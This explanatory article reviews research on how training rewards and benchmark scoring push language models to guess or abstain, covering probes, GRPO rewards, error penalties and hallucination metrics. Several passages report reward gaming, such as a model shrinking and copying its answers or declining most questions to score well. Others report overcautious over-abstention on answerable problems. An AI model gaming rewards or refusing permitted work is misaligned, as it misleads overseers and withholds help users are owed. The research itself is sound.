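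### Is post-training to blame?

Gao and colleagues argue that H-neurons arise during pretraining. The classifiers they trained on the finished models still predicted false answers better than chance when applied to the corresponding base models. In most of the models, post-training had also changed these neurons less than it changed the average neuron.

This is evidence against the idea that post-training creates hallucination from nothing, and it is consistent with what Kalai and colleagues proved about text prediction. But a neuron's activity depends on its inputs as well as its own weights, so post-training could leave an H-neuron almost unchanged and still make it more active by altering earlier parts of the network. The comparison between Haiku and the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen models suggests that post-training could also add or remove the step that leads to abstention.

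The four tests of over-compliance also used post-trained models, and it isn't clear what over-compliance would mean for a base model. The same neurons might help a base model write a plausible continuation and help a chatbot satisfy a request. If so, the neurons formed in pretraining, and post-training gave them much of their effect on users. Naboulsi found that post-trained models cite sources far more often than their base models do, which would fit this explanation but doesn't test it.

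### Familiar names and forgotten facts

Abstaining on unfamiliar names would not prevent errors like the one about Karpathy, because his name is familiar. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognizing a name and answering correctly about it. In four Bielik models, a probe separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.99. Yet the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. When the grading ignored harmless omissions, the numbers were 6 and 33.

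The small models usually identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The signals that detected invented names were much less reliable for these errors. Comparing five answers to the same question worked better, because the answers tended to differ when the model was wrong. Across 2,520 responses about athletes, the four models declined to answer twice in total.

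According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), false answers that have little connection with the subject of the question look unusual inside the model. Others come from a strong but misleading association with the subject, and the model produces them in much the same way as a correct answer, so a probe has little to detect. Karpathy's association with deep learning probably led to an error of this second kind, though nobody has tested that example this way.

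A model can also treat an invented name as familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. Both are much newer than Haiku 3.5, so the problem has not gone away. But the test recorded only the models' answers, so it does not show whether they internally registered the names as familiar or answered yes despite an internal signal that the names were unknown.

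### A readable signal is not the same as knowing

When a probe detects that an answer is false, it shows only that researchers can extract that information from the model. The model itself may not know the answer is false, just as a patient may not know about an infection that a blood test reveals. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar when they asked the small Gemma 2 model whether it was sure it knew a player, film or song. It leaned toward yes even for unknown names, although its internal activity distinguished them from known ones.

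A probe's predictions may also depend more on the question than on the model's internal activity. Questions about obscure subjects are harder, so a classifier can often predict an error from the question alone. Kazei compared probes with classifiers given only the question's text, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, using the model's internal activity improved predictions of answer correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, within the test's normal variation.

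The improvement was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B. On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, it was about 25 points, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B. A larger Qwen model did barely better than the small one, so size is unlikely to be the reason. Kazei points out that Meta's training for Llama 3 included examples of declining to answer questions that the model had confidently answered wrong. That training may have made the signal clearer, but the two families differ in many other ways.

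Changing a signal inside the model and watching the response gives stronger evidence than only reading the signal, because it shows that the signal can affect behavior. But the change may do less than it seems to. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B toward abstention on questions it had got wrong, nearly all of its responses opened with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only about 30% of the responses were abstentions, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words worked about as well, so the change had mainly affected how the response started.

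To invent a source knowingly, a model would have to represent that particular source as false and give it anyway. None of these experiments shows a model doing this. In the Karpathy case, the active features were those normally active when the model knows the answer, which is evidence against deliberate invention. Kazei also searched 32,768 features in Qwen3-1.7B and found none that marked an answer as made up, but this is weak evidence because those features captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

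These signals can still be useful for training, because a reward for abstaining can teach a model to act on information it already has, whether or not that information counts as knowledge.

### When a false sense of familiarity competes with the incentive explanation

The model's sense of familiarity may be inaccurate, or the model may answer even when that sense is too weak. The first problem would be an alternative to the incentive explanation, while the second would be part of it.

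Suppose a model gets 100 requests for papers by familiar researchers. It can correctly name a suitable paper for 70 of them, but its familiarity signal is equally strong for all 100. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering every request earns 70 − 30 = 40 points, so the model should answer them all. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, answering every request loses 200 points overall, so the model should abstain on them all, giving up 70 correct answers. No penalty can make it abstain only on the 30 it would get wrong, because the signal is the same for every request. In this case, the faulty signal is an alternative to the incentive explanation. The model would need a better signal, such as disagreement between several attempts.

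If the familiarity signal is weaker for the 30 papers the model can't recall, the training incentive works by changing how strong that signal must be before the model answers. Binary grading favors answering even when the signal is faint, while a penalty for errors would favor a higher threshold.

The Karpathy error may involve both a faulty signal and too weak a requirement for answering. Haiku had learned to abstain, as its response about Batson shows, so it can't simply have learned that any answer beats "I don't know". Karpathy's name activated the "known answer" features although the model gave a paper he didn't write, which suggests a faulty signal. But the features were only weakly active, so requiring stronger activation might have prevented the error. The experiments don't show how many correct answers this would also have prevented.

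The Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen models that never abstained on Polish names are a clearer case. Their internal activity distinguished most invented names from real ones, and better training could have taught them to use that signal to abstain. Retraining one of them with different rewards would show whether it starts to use the signal and whether the signal itself improves.

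## Changing the reward during training: experiments with and without credit for "I don't know"

The best way to test whether rewards teach models to guess is to train copies of one model on the same questions, changing only the reward, and see which copies abstain. Several research groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly with small open models and short questions.

### What example answers teach

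A model can also learn to guess from example answers, without any reward. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the examples that matched what it knew, but its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned the new facts.

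Kang and colleagues suggested a reason in the same year. According to the summary of their work in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a fine-tuned model that can't answer a question imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. It answers confidently if those responses were confident answers, and should abstain if they were "I don't know".

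Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tried both kinds of example on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one copy on correct answers to factual questions. Across four tests, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its abstentions fell from 14.8% to zero. They trained another copy with a form of R-Tuning, in which they sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". This copy answered 33.5% of questions wrongly and abstained on 46.6%.

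The choice of examples can therefore push a model either way, which fits Naboulsi's finding that most of the rise in fabricated citations came with supervised fine-tuning. But both copies also lost other abilities. The original model correctly answered 83.0% of grade-school mathematics problems, while the copy trained on correct answers managed only 16.3%, so some of that copy's extra factual errors may also come from general damage. The R-Tuning copy abstained on 91.3% of the same problems, far more than its lack of knowledge justified.

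### One step of reinforcement learning

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments described here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

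If a model currently abstains on a question half the time, and is right one time in ten when it answers, a typical group of 20 attempts would contain ten abstentions, nine wrong answers and one right answer. The table shows the advantage of each attempt under binary grading and under a reward that subtracts a point for errors.

| Attempt | Number | Score: 1 or 0 | Advantage | Score: 1, 0 or −1 | Advantage |
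|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | +4.36 | 1 | +2.40 |
| Abstention | 10 | 0 | −0.23 | 0 | +0.69 |
| Wrong answer | 9 | 0 | −0.23 | −1 | −1.03 |

Binary grading penalizes an abstention exactly as much as a wrong answer. But one of the ten guesses is correct, so the guesses have an average advantage of +0.23, compared with −0.23 for the abstentions. The model can't tell in advance which guess will be correct, so reinforcing the correct one also reinforces the decision to answer. Training also makes the model more likely to repeat the right answer to this question. That doesn't help it answer a new question correctly, but the tendency to answer can carry over.

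With a one-point penalty for errors, the result reverses. The guesses now average −0.69 and the abstentions +0.69, so training makes the model abstain more. A guess with probability *q* of being right scores 2*q* − 1 on average, so training favors abstaining when *q* is below 50%.

The model also learns from more groups of attempts under the three-valued reward than under binary grading. In a group of eight attempts with four guesses, there is a 66% chance that every guess is wrong. The model then learns nothing under binary grading, as with company numbers, which it has no real chance of guessing. The three-valued reward still favors the abstentions, so it would discourage guessing even company numbers whenever a group contained both a guess and an abstention.

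### Training that rewards only right answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effects of binary grading. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply received no reward.

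The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer. All four models abstained less often on all three tests. On one set of mathematical word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%.

One of the tests contains factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The training had included only mathematics, so the habit of answering spread to another subject. The argument that reinforcement learning encourages invented birthdays depends on this kind of spread. The evidence is still indirect, because the wording of a question about aliens is enough to show that something is odd. Kalai's birthday is a real date, so a model has to check its own memory to determine whether to abstain.

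Shi and colleagues also trained copies of the models on a mixture in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. They used another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to make these from ordinary problems, for example by deleting a fact needed for the solution. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, but the problem doesn't give the starting number. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training on the mixture, the same model answered "I don't know".

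Each cell below gives the result after ordinary training, then after training on the mixture. The last column is the average accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Abstained on altered mathematics problems | Accuracy on answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 94% | 1%, 73% | 52.8%, 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9%, 99% | 2%, 90% | 53.4%, 49.8% |
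| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16%, 35% | 0%, 1% | 49.4%, 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1%, 70% | 0%, 75% | 33.8%, 31.8% |

Three of the four models learned to abstain while losing two to four percentage points of accuracy. The smallest model needed a mixture with at least 30% unanswerable problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about 25%, compared with 36% after ordinary training.

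The accuracy loss follows from the reward, which gave a point for abstaining on an unanswerable problem but nothing for abstaining on an answerable one. A model that can't tell which kind it has earns more on average by abstaining when the chance that the problem is unanswerable is higher than the chance that its best guess is right. On a hard problem, that can easily happen even though a solution exists.

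The results for factual questions are less impressive than they look, because Shi and colleagues tested the models on 1,032 unanswerable questions but no answerable ones. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 99%, might also give that reply to many questions it could answer. A manual check of a sample of the training problems also found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed to produce a good unanswerable problem.

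### Reasoning models and missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions that call for abstention, including ones with false premises or missing details. In one question, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, two models fine-tuned for reasoning, abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They often made up the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made this worse.

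Both models learned to reason by imitating worked answers from other models, with no reward for correctness at that stage, so this result is less direct evidence about reinforcement learning than it is often taken to be. The Tülu 3 checkpoints provide more direct evidence. Post-training as a whole improved abstention in that series, except on questions with missing context, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced it. In Naboulsi's tests of the same series, that stage hardly changed the rate of fabricated citations. A model can therefore abstain less on unanswerable questions without inventing more references.

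Reasoning models seem to have some information about whether a question is answerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that they have an internal understanding of whether a mathematics problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, a different reward could train them to use that information when deciding whether to answer.

### Charging for wrong answers

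In the most direct comparison, Wei and colleagues trained copies of two models on the same factual questions with two different rewards. The first gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The second was the same except that it gave 0 for "I don't know". The first reward's −1 for abstaining is no harsher than the 0 given by binary grading, because GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0.

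The table gives averages over four tests in which the models answered from memory.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstaining scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstaining scored 0, errors −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Abstaining scored as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
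| Abstaining scored 0, errors −1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is strong evidence that binary grading can cause a model to guess. The two trained copies of Llama started with the same knowledge and saw the same questions. The copy trained with binary grading never abstained, while the other abstained on almost half the questions.

The copy that abstained gave 42.8 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the other copy and 5.7 points fewer right ones, so only about 12% of the guesses it avoided would have been right. Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, 9% of the extra answers it gave were right. For Qwen, about 15% of the guesses it avoided would have been right. However, Qwen gave fewer right answers after training than before, so it had probably started to abstain on some questions it could have answered correctly.

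Changing the reward didn't supply missing facts either. Wei and colleagues selected hard questions that almost no training method enabled the model to answer, even with retrieved documents. The copy trained with a reward that scored a wrong answer the same as "I don't know" was wrong on nearly all of them. The copy whose reward scored a wrong answer lower abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the remaining 15.5%. Both copies lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, and the difference in reward explains most of why one guessed where the other abstained.

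The researchers also tracked abstention during training. It became more common on questions where no attempt was right and less common where at least one was. They describe the second kind of group as penalizing abstention, but it doesn't always. In the worked example, with one right answer and nine wrong ones, abstaining was still favored. Abstention probably declined in those groups because the model could usually answer the questions.

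The new habit carried over to mathematics without the damage that imitation had caused. On the same grade-school problems, the copy trained with the three-valued reward answered 84.6% correctly and abstained on 2.7%.

These results depended on an accurate checker. Wei and colleagues normally had a language model judge whether an answer was right. When they replaced that judge with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and gave almost no right answers. A fixed rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

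The same problem could easily arise with references, which are hard to check automatically. Suppose 60% of a model's references are real, but the checker fails to find a quarter of the real ones. The apparent success rate would be 45%, below the 50% threshold, so training would teach the model to stop giving references that were more likely real than not.

### How much abstaining should be worth

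Developers can change how often a model abstains by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining *r*, answering has the higher expected score when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tested *r* at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 using Llama with retrieved documents, and the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, respectively. As *r* rose from −0.5 to 0.5, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 15.8% and right answers fell from 57.7% to 50.5%.

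In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) saw much sharper changes in one of their two models. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
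| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% |

Changing the reward by a quarter of a point raised Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78% of questions. Before training, it had answered about 47% of questions correctly. If a model can barely tell its good answers from its bad ones, its confidence is close to 47% on almost every question, so it should answer nearly everything when the threshold is 37.5% and almost nothing when it is 50%. A familiarity signal that is equally strong for every name produces the same all-or-nothing result. Qwen was more accurate and could probably tell its good answers from its bad ones more reliably, so its abstention rate changed gradually.

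Jha and colleagues describe rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 as moderate and say they reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. That does not fit Granite, which stopped answering altogether at 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

Another way to move the threshold is to keep the score for abstaining at 0 and change the penalty for errors. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li call this Reinforced Hesitation. For each penalty, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems.

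| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first point of penalty almost halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. But raising the penalty from 5 to 10 points lost about eight right answers for each error avoided. That still makes sense if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but few questions are like that. Mohamadi and colleagues say that developers have to choose the penalty by experiment.

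The trade-off was easier to see as it developed in logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. The share of puzzles it solved fell from about 84% to 77.5%.

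With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. It probably started answering easy puzzles again because it had kept attempting a few and was rewarded when it got them right. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle. Since it made no attempts, it could not be rewarded for correct answers, so training could not lead it to answer again even if it had become good enough to do so.

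### When a model never tries abstaining

Reinforcement learning can strengthen "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it. On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training, so with eight attempts per problem, only about one problem in 400 would produce an abstention. After Jha and colleagues trained it with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it still never abstained.

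They got around this by first fine-tuning Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers fell from 46% to 35%.

On the mathematics problems, the version that put "I don't know" only where the model had been wrong, as R-Tuning does, gave fewer right answers (21.3%) and more wrong ones (33.7%) than the random version. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the large number of "I don't know" examples, which left the model abstaining about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

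The Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen models that never abstained in Brzezinka's tests probably have the same problem. A better reward alone might not get them to abstain, because there would be no abstentions to reward. They would first need examples of abstaining, or a prompt that made them abstain occasionally.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with the following reward:

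reward = *c* − (*s* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the confidence score in the model's output, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a common measure of how good a probability forecast is.

Suppose again that an answer has a 10% chance of being right. If the model states 10% confidence, it gets 0.19 when it is right and loses 0.01 when it is wrong, for an average of +0.01. If it states 90% confidence, it gets 0.99 when it is right and loses 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.63, so overstating its confidence now lowers its average reward.

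The first term, *c*, keeps the model from giving bad answers on purpose. With the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by writing something certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that states its confidence honestly earns *q*² on average, so it earns more for answers that are more likely to be correct.

Damani and colleagues point out that some other well-known scores would not work here. With the logarithmic score, a model that has a 10% chance of being right and says so would average about −0.23 points. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score zero.

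Researchers trained one copy of a model with the new reward and another with binary grading, on questions whose answers depend on several paragraphs of text. In many cases, they had removed a paragraph the model needed. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with binary grading. But the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points with the new reward and 37 with binary grading.

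The new reward helped less on unfamiliar material. On six other tests, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for binary grading and 40 for the original model. A 21-point gap is still too large for a user to take the stated percentages literally.

Asking for more careful reasoning had a much smaller effect than changing the reward. When the researchers told the copy trained with binary grading to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the gap on the original task fell only from 37 to 34 points.

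For mathematics, they also tried a short round of fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on five unrelated tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it.

A model trained this way doesn't abstain. If asked for a birthday it doesn't know, it should still give a date and add that the date is probably wrong. That is more useful than a confident guess, but someone who copies an invented reference into a paper may leave out the warning. A developer can make the system abstain by having software hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a chosen level.

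Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their own on the hard mathematics problems. At a penalty of 1, the two performed about equally well. At a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers to fewer than 3% of problems, but the model trained directly on that penalty got 62.9% right, compared with 42.7% for the model with a confidence cutoff. The cutoff excluded many right answers because their stated confidence was below the required 91%. However, a developer can change the cutoff without retraining the model.

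### Stating the penalty without retraining

Open rubrics tell an existing model the penalty for an error, which would take fewer resources than retraining it. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. They told the models to maximize their expected score, with 0 points for "I don't know" and a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

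No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, or in a control version without a penalty. The models gave about 70,000 answers in total, with error rates from 6% to 36% depending on the model and penalty. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses about five points per question on average, so it would have scored much better by never answering. The models also hardly ever abstained on grade-school mathematics problems.

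On graduate-level science questions, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and the rate for DeepSeek's standard chat model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The paper's claim that frontier models almost never abstain is therefore too strong, although even these two models abstained much less often than the penalty warranted.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. That is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the cause, because companies don't publish the rewards they use. A model whose confidence in its medical answers was far too high would also keep answering despite the penalty. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain at least one case, though. Given an ambiguous question about salaries and a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", then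 gave a wrong number. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better.

The researchers also trained one copy of their mathematics model with a penalty that varied from problem to problem and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the copies trained on a single penalty each. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty. So a reward can teach a model to be cautious, but teaching it to adjust its caution to the penalty for each question seems to be harder.

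### From short answers to lists of references

None of the models in these experiments had to supply references from memory, and a reference list is hard to classify as right, wrong or abstained. Suppose a model can recall five papers whose chances of being real are 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If each reference earns 1 point when it is real and loses 1 when it is invented, the model does best by listing the first three. If the whole list earns 1 point when every reference is real and loses 1 otherwise, the model does best by giving only the safest one. If the user demands exactly five under that same rule, the chance that all are real is about 1%, so the model should decline, even though this withholds three references that are probably real.

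Tasks that call for longer answers also give a model more ways to earn reward without being more useful. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write answers from passages supplied with the question. The reward was the share of sentences that an automatic checker judged the passages to support. Training Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO raised that share from 87.1% to 98.9% on one set of questions. But the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, the proportion of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and a measure of how often the answers contained the correct facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

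When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1% before training. It had been given the passages, so it was abstaining far too often. Declining had become an easy way to score well, as inventing an answer is when training rewards answering.

Pham and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied or empty sentence is rewarded whenever the rest of the answer scores well. They changed the method to score each sentence separately and to give credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that added information that wasn't in the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the models typically wrote 38% fewer unsupported sentences of their own and 46% more supported ones.

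Scoring references one at a time would follow the same principle. A model asked for five papers could then earn credit for the three it can cite correctly and lose nothing for omitting the other two. This would work only if the reward didn't penalize lists shorter than five and the checker could reliably find the three real papers.

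## Scoring that charges for wrong answers: open rubrics and the AA-Omniscience test

Companies rarely publish their training rewards, but they publish test scores and compete on them. If popular tests deducted points for wrong answers, a method that makes a model guess less could raise its score instead of lowering it, and developers would have more reason to use it. Kalai and colleagues scored one such method under several rules, using four commercial models.

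### Answering twice

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions about details such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. In February 2026, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question twice. Each model then compared its two answers. If it judged them consistent, the first answer counted, and otherwise the system abstained.

The check relies on invented answers changing between attempts, as invented references usually did in Naser's test. It can't catch an error that the model repeats, and models repeated many false package names. It also takes three requests to the model instead of one.

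Kalai and colleagues first asked the questions without saying how they would score the answers. They then repeated the test with open rubrics that offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. The table gives the scores in penalty form, where abstaining earns 0. Each cell shows the score for the model alone, then for the model with the check.

| Model | Right, plain question | Wrong, plain question | Score, told no penalty | Score, told penalty of 1 |
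|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

On the plain questions, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude, but it also removed some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 percentage points of accuracy and avoided 19 points of errors, so about a third of the answers the check removed had been right. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show Gemini 10 points lower with the check, even though it is more reliable that way. If each error carried a penalty of more than about half a point, all four models would score higher with the check.

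A test can favor caution even if nobody tells the model about the penalty. When the researchers deducted a point for each error on the plain questions, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

The open rubric keeps the check from lowering accuracy when only accuracy counts. With no penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.71 to 0.73. But the rule in that condition was never to abstain, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one. The gain therefore came from having a second attempt. A developer who knew that a benchmark counted only right answers could do the same without any note in the question. The result is better evidence that one system can do well under different rules, if it knows which rule applies, than that open rubrics are needed to reward caution.

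### Why models can ignore a penalty that still changes the ranking

The models did respond to the stated penalty without the check. Under a one-point penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty wasn't stated in the question and 0.18 when it was. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty grew.

The models abstained far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero without the check, worse than if it had always abstained. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Gemini 3 Pro came close to that threshold, with about 72% of its answers right on the plain questions. Withholding about a sixth of its wrong answers would have raised its score to zero.

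*Honesty over Accuracy* found an even weaker response to penalties. Its eleven models almost never abstained on medical and mathematics questions, despite penalties of up to 100 points. Part of the difference may come from the questions. SimpleQA asks for an isolated fact, so a model that can't recall it has little to work with. The medical questions list possible answers, and a mathematics problem contains everything needed to attempt a solution, so a model can nearly always produce a plausible answer. Some of the models Kalai and his co-authors used were also newer.

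The two results are compatible for another reason. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested whether a model adjusts its answers to a numerical penalty in its prompt. A system that compares answers abstains when two of them disagree, whether or not the model responds to the penalty. A score that penalizes errors can therefore favor a more careful system even if today's models are bad at following the rule.

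An experiment on four finished models can't show whether developers would then choose the careful system. It helps to look at a public ranking that already penalizes errors.

### What the hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025, making much the same complaint about binary grading. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

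*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Using a model makes it possible to produce thousands of questions, but some of the questions or stored answers may be faulty as a result.

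The main result of AA-Omniscience is a net score from −100 to 100, calculated as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

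The rate leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a correct one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of the model's answers that are false.

Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 68 |
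| B | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% | 35 |

Model A gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Model B, but its hallucination rate is twice as high because it is more likely to make up an answer when it doesn't know something.

A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either. Artificial Analysis reported that in September 2026 the lowest rate on the test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

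In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The next table gives results on the revised test, with each model at maximum or high reasoning effort. The rates for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

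| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65–79% | 12–21% | 9–14% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Some of these figures were calculated from published ones. Fable 5.2's rate follows from its accuracy and its net score of 67, and Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its rate and its net score of 48. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable 5.2's, so it must lie between those of the two Claude models. The other columns follow from accuracy and the rate.

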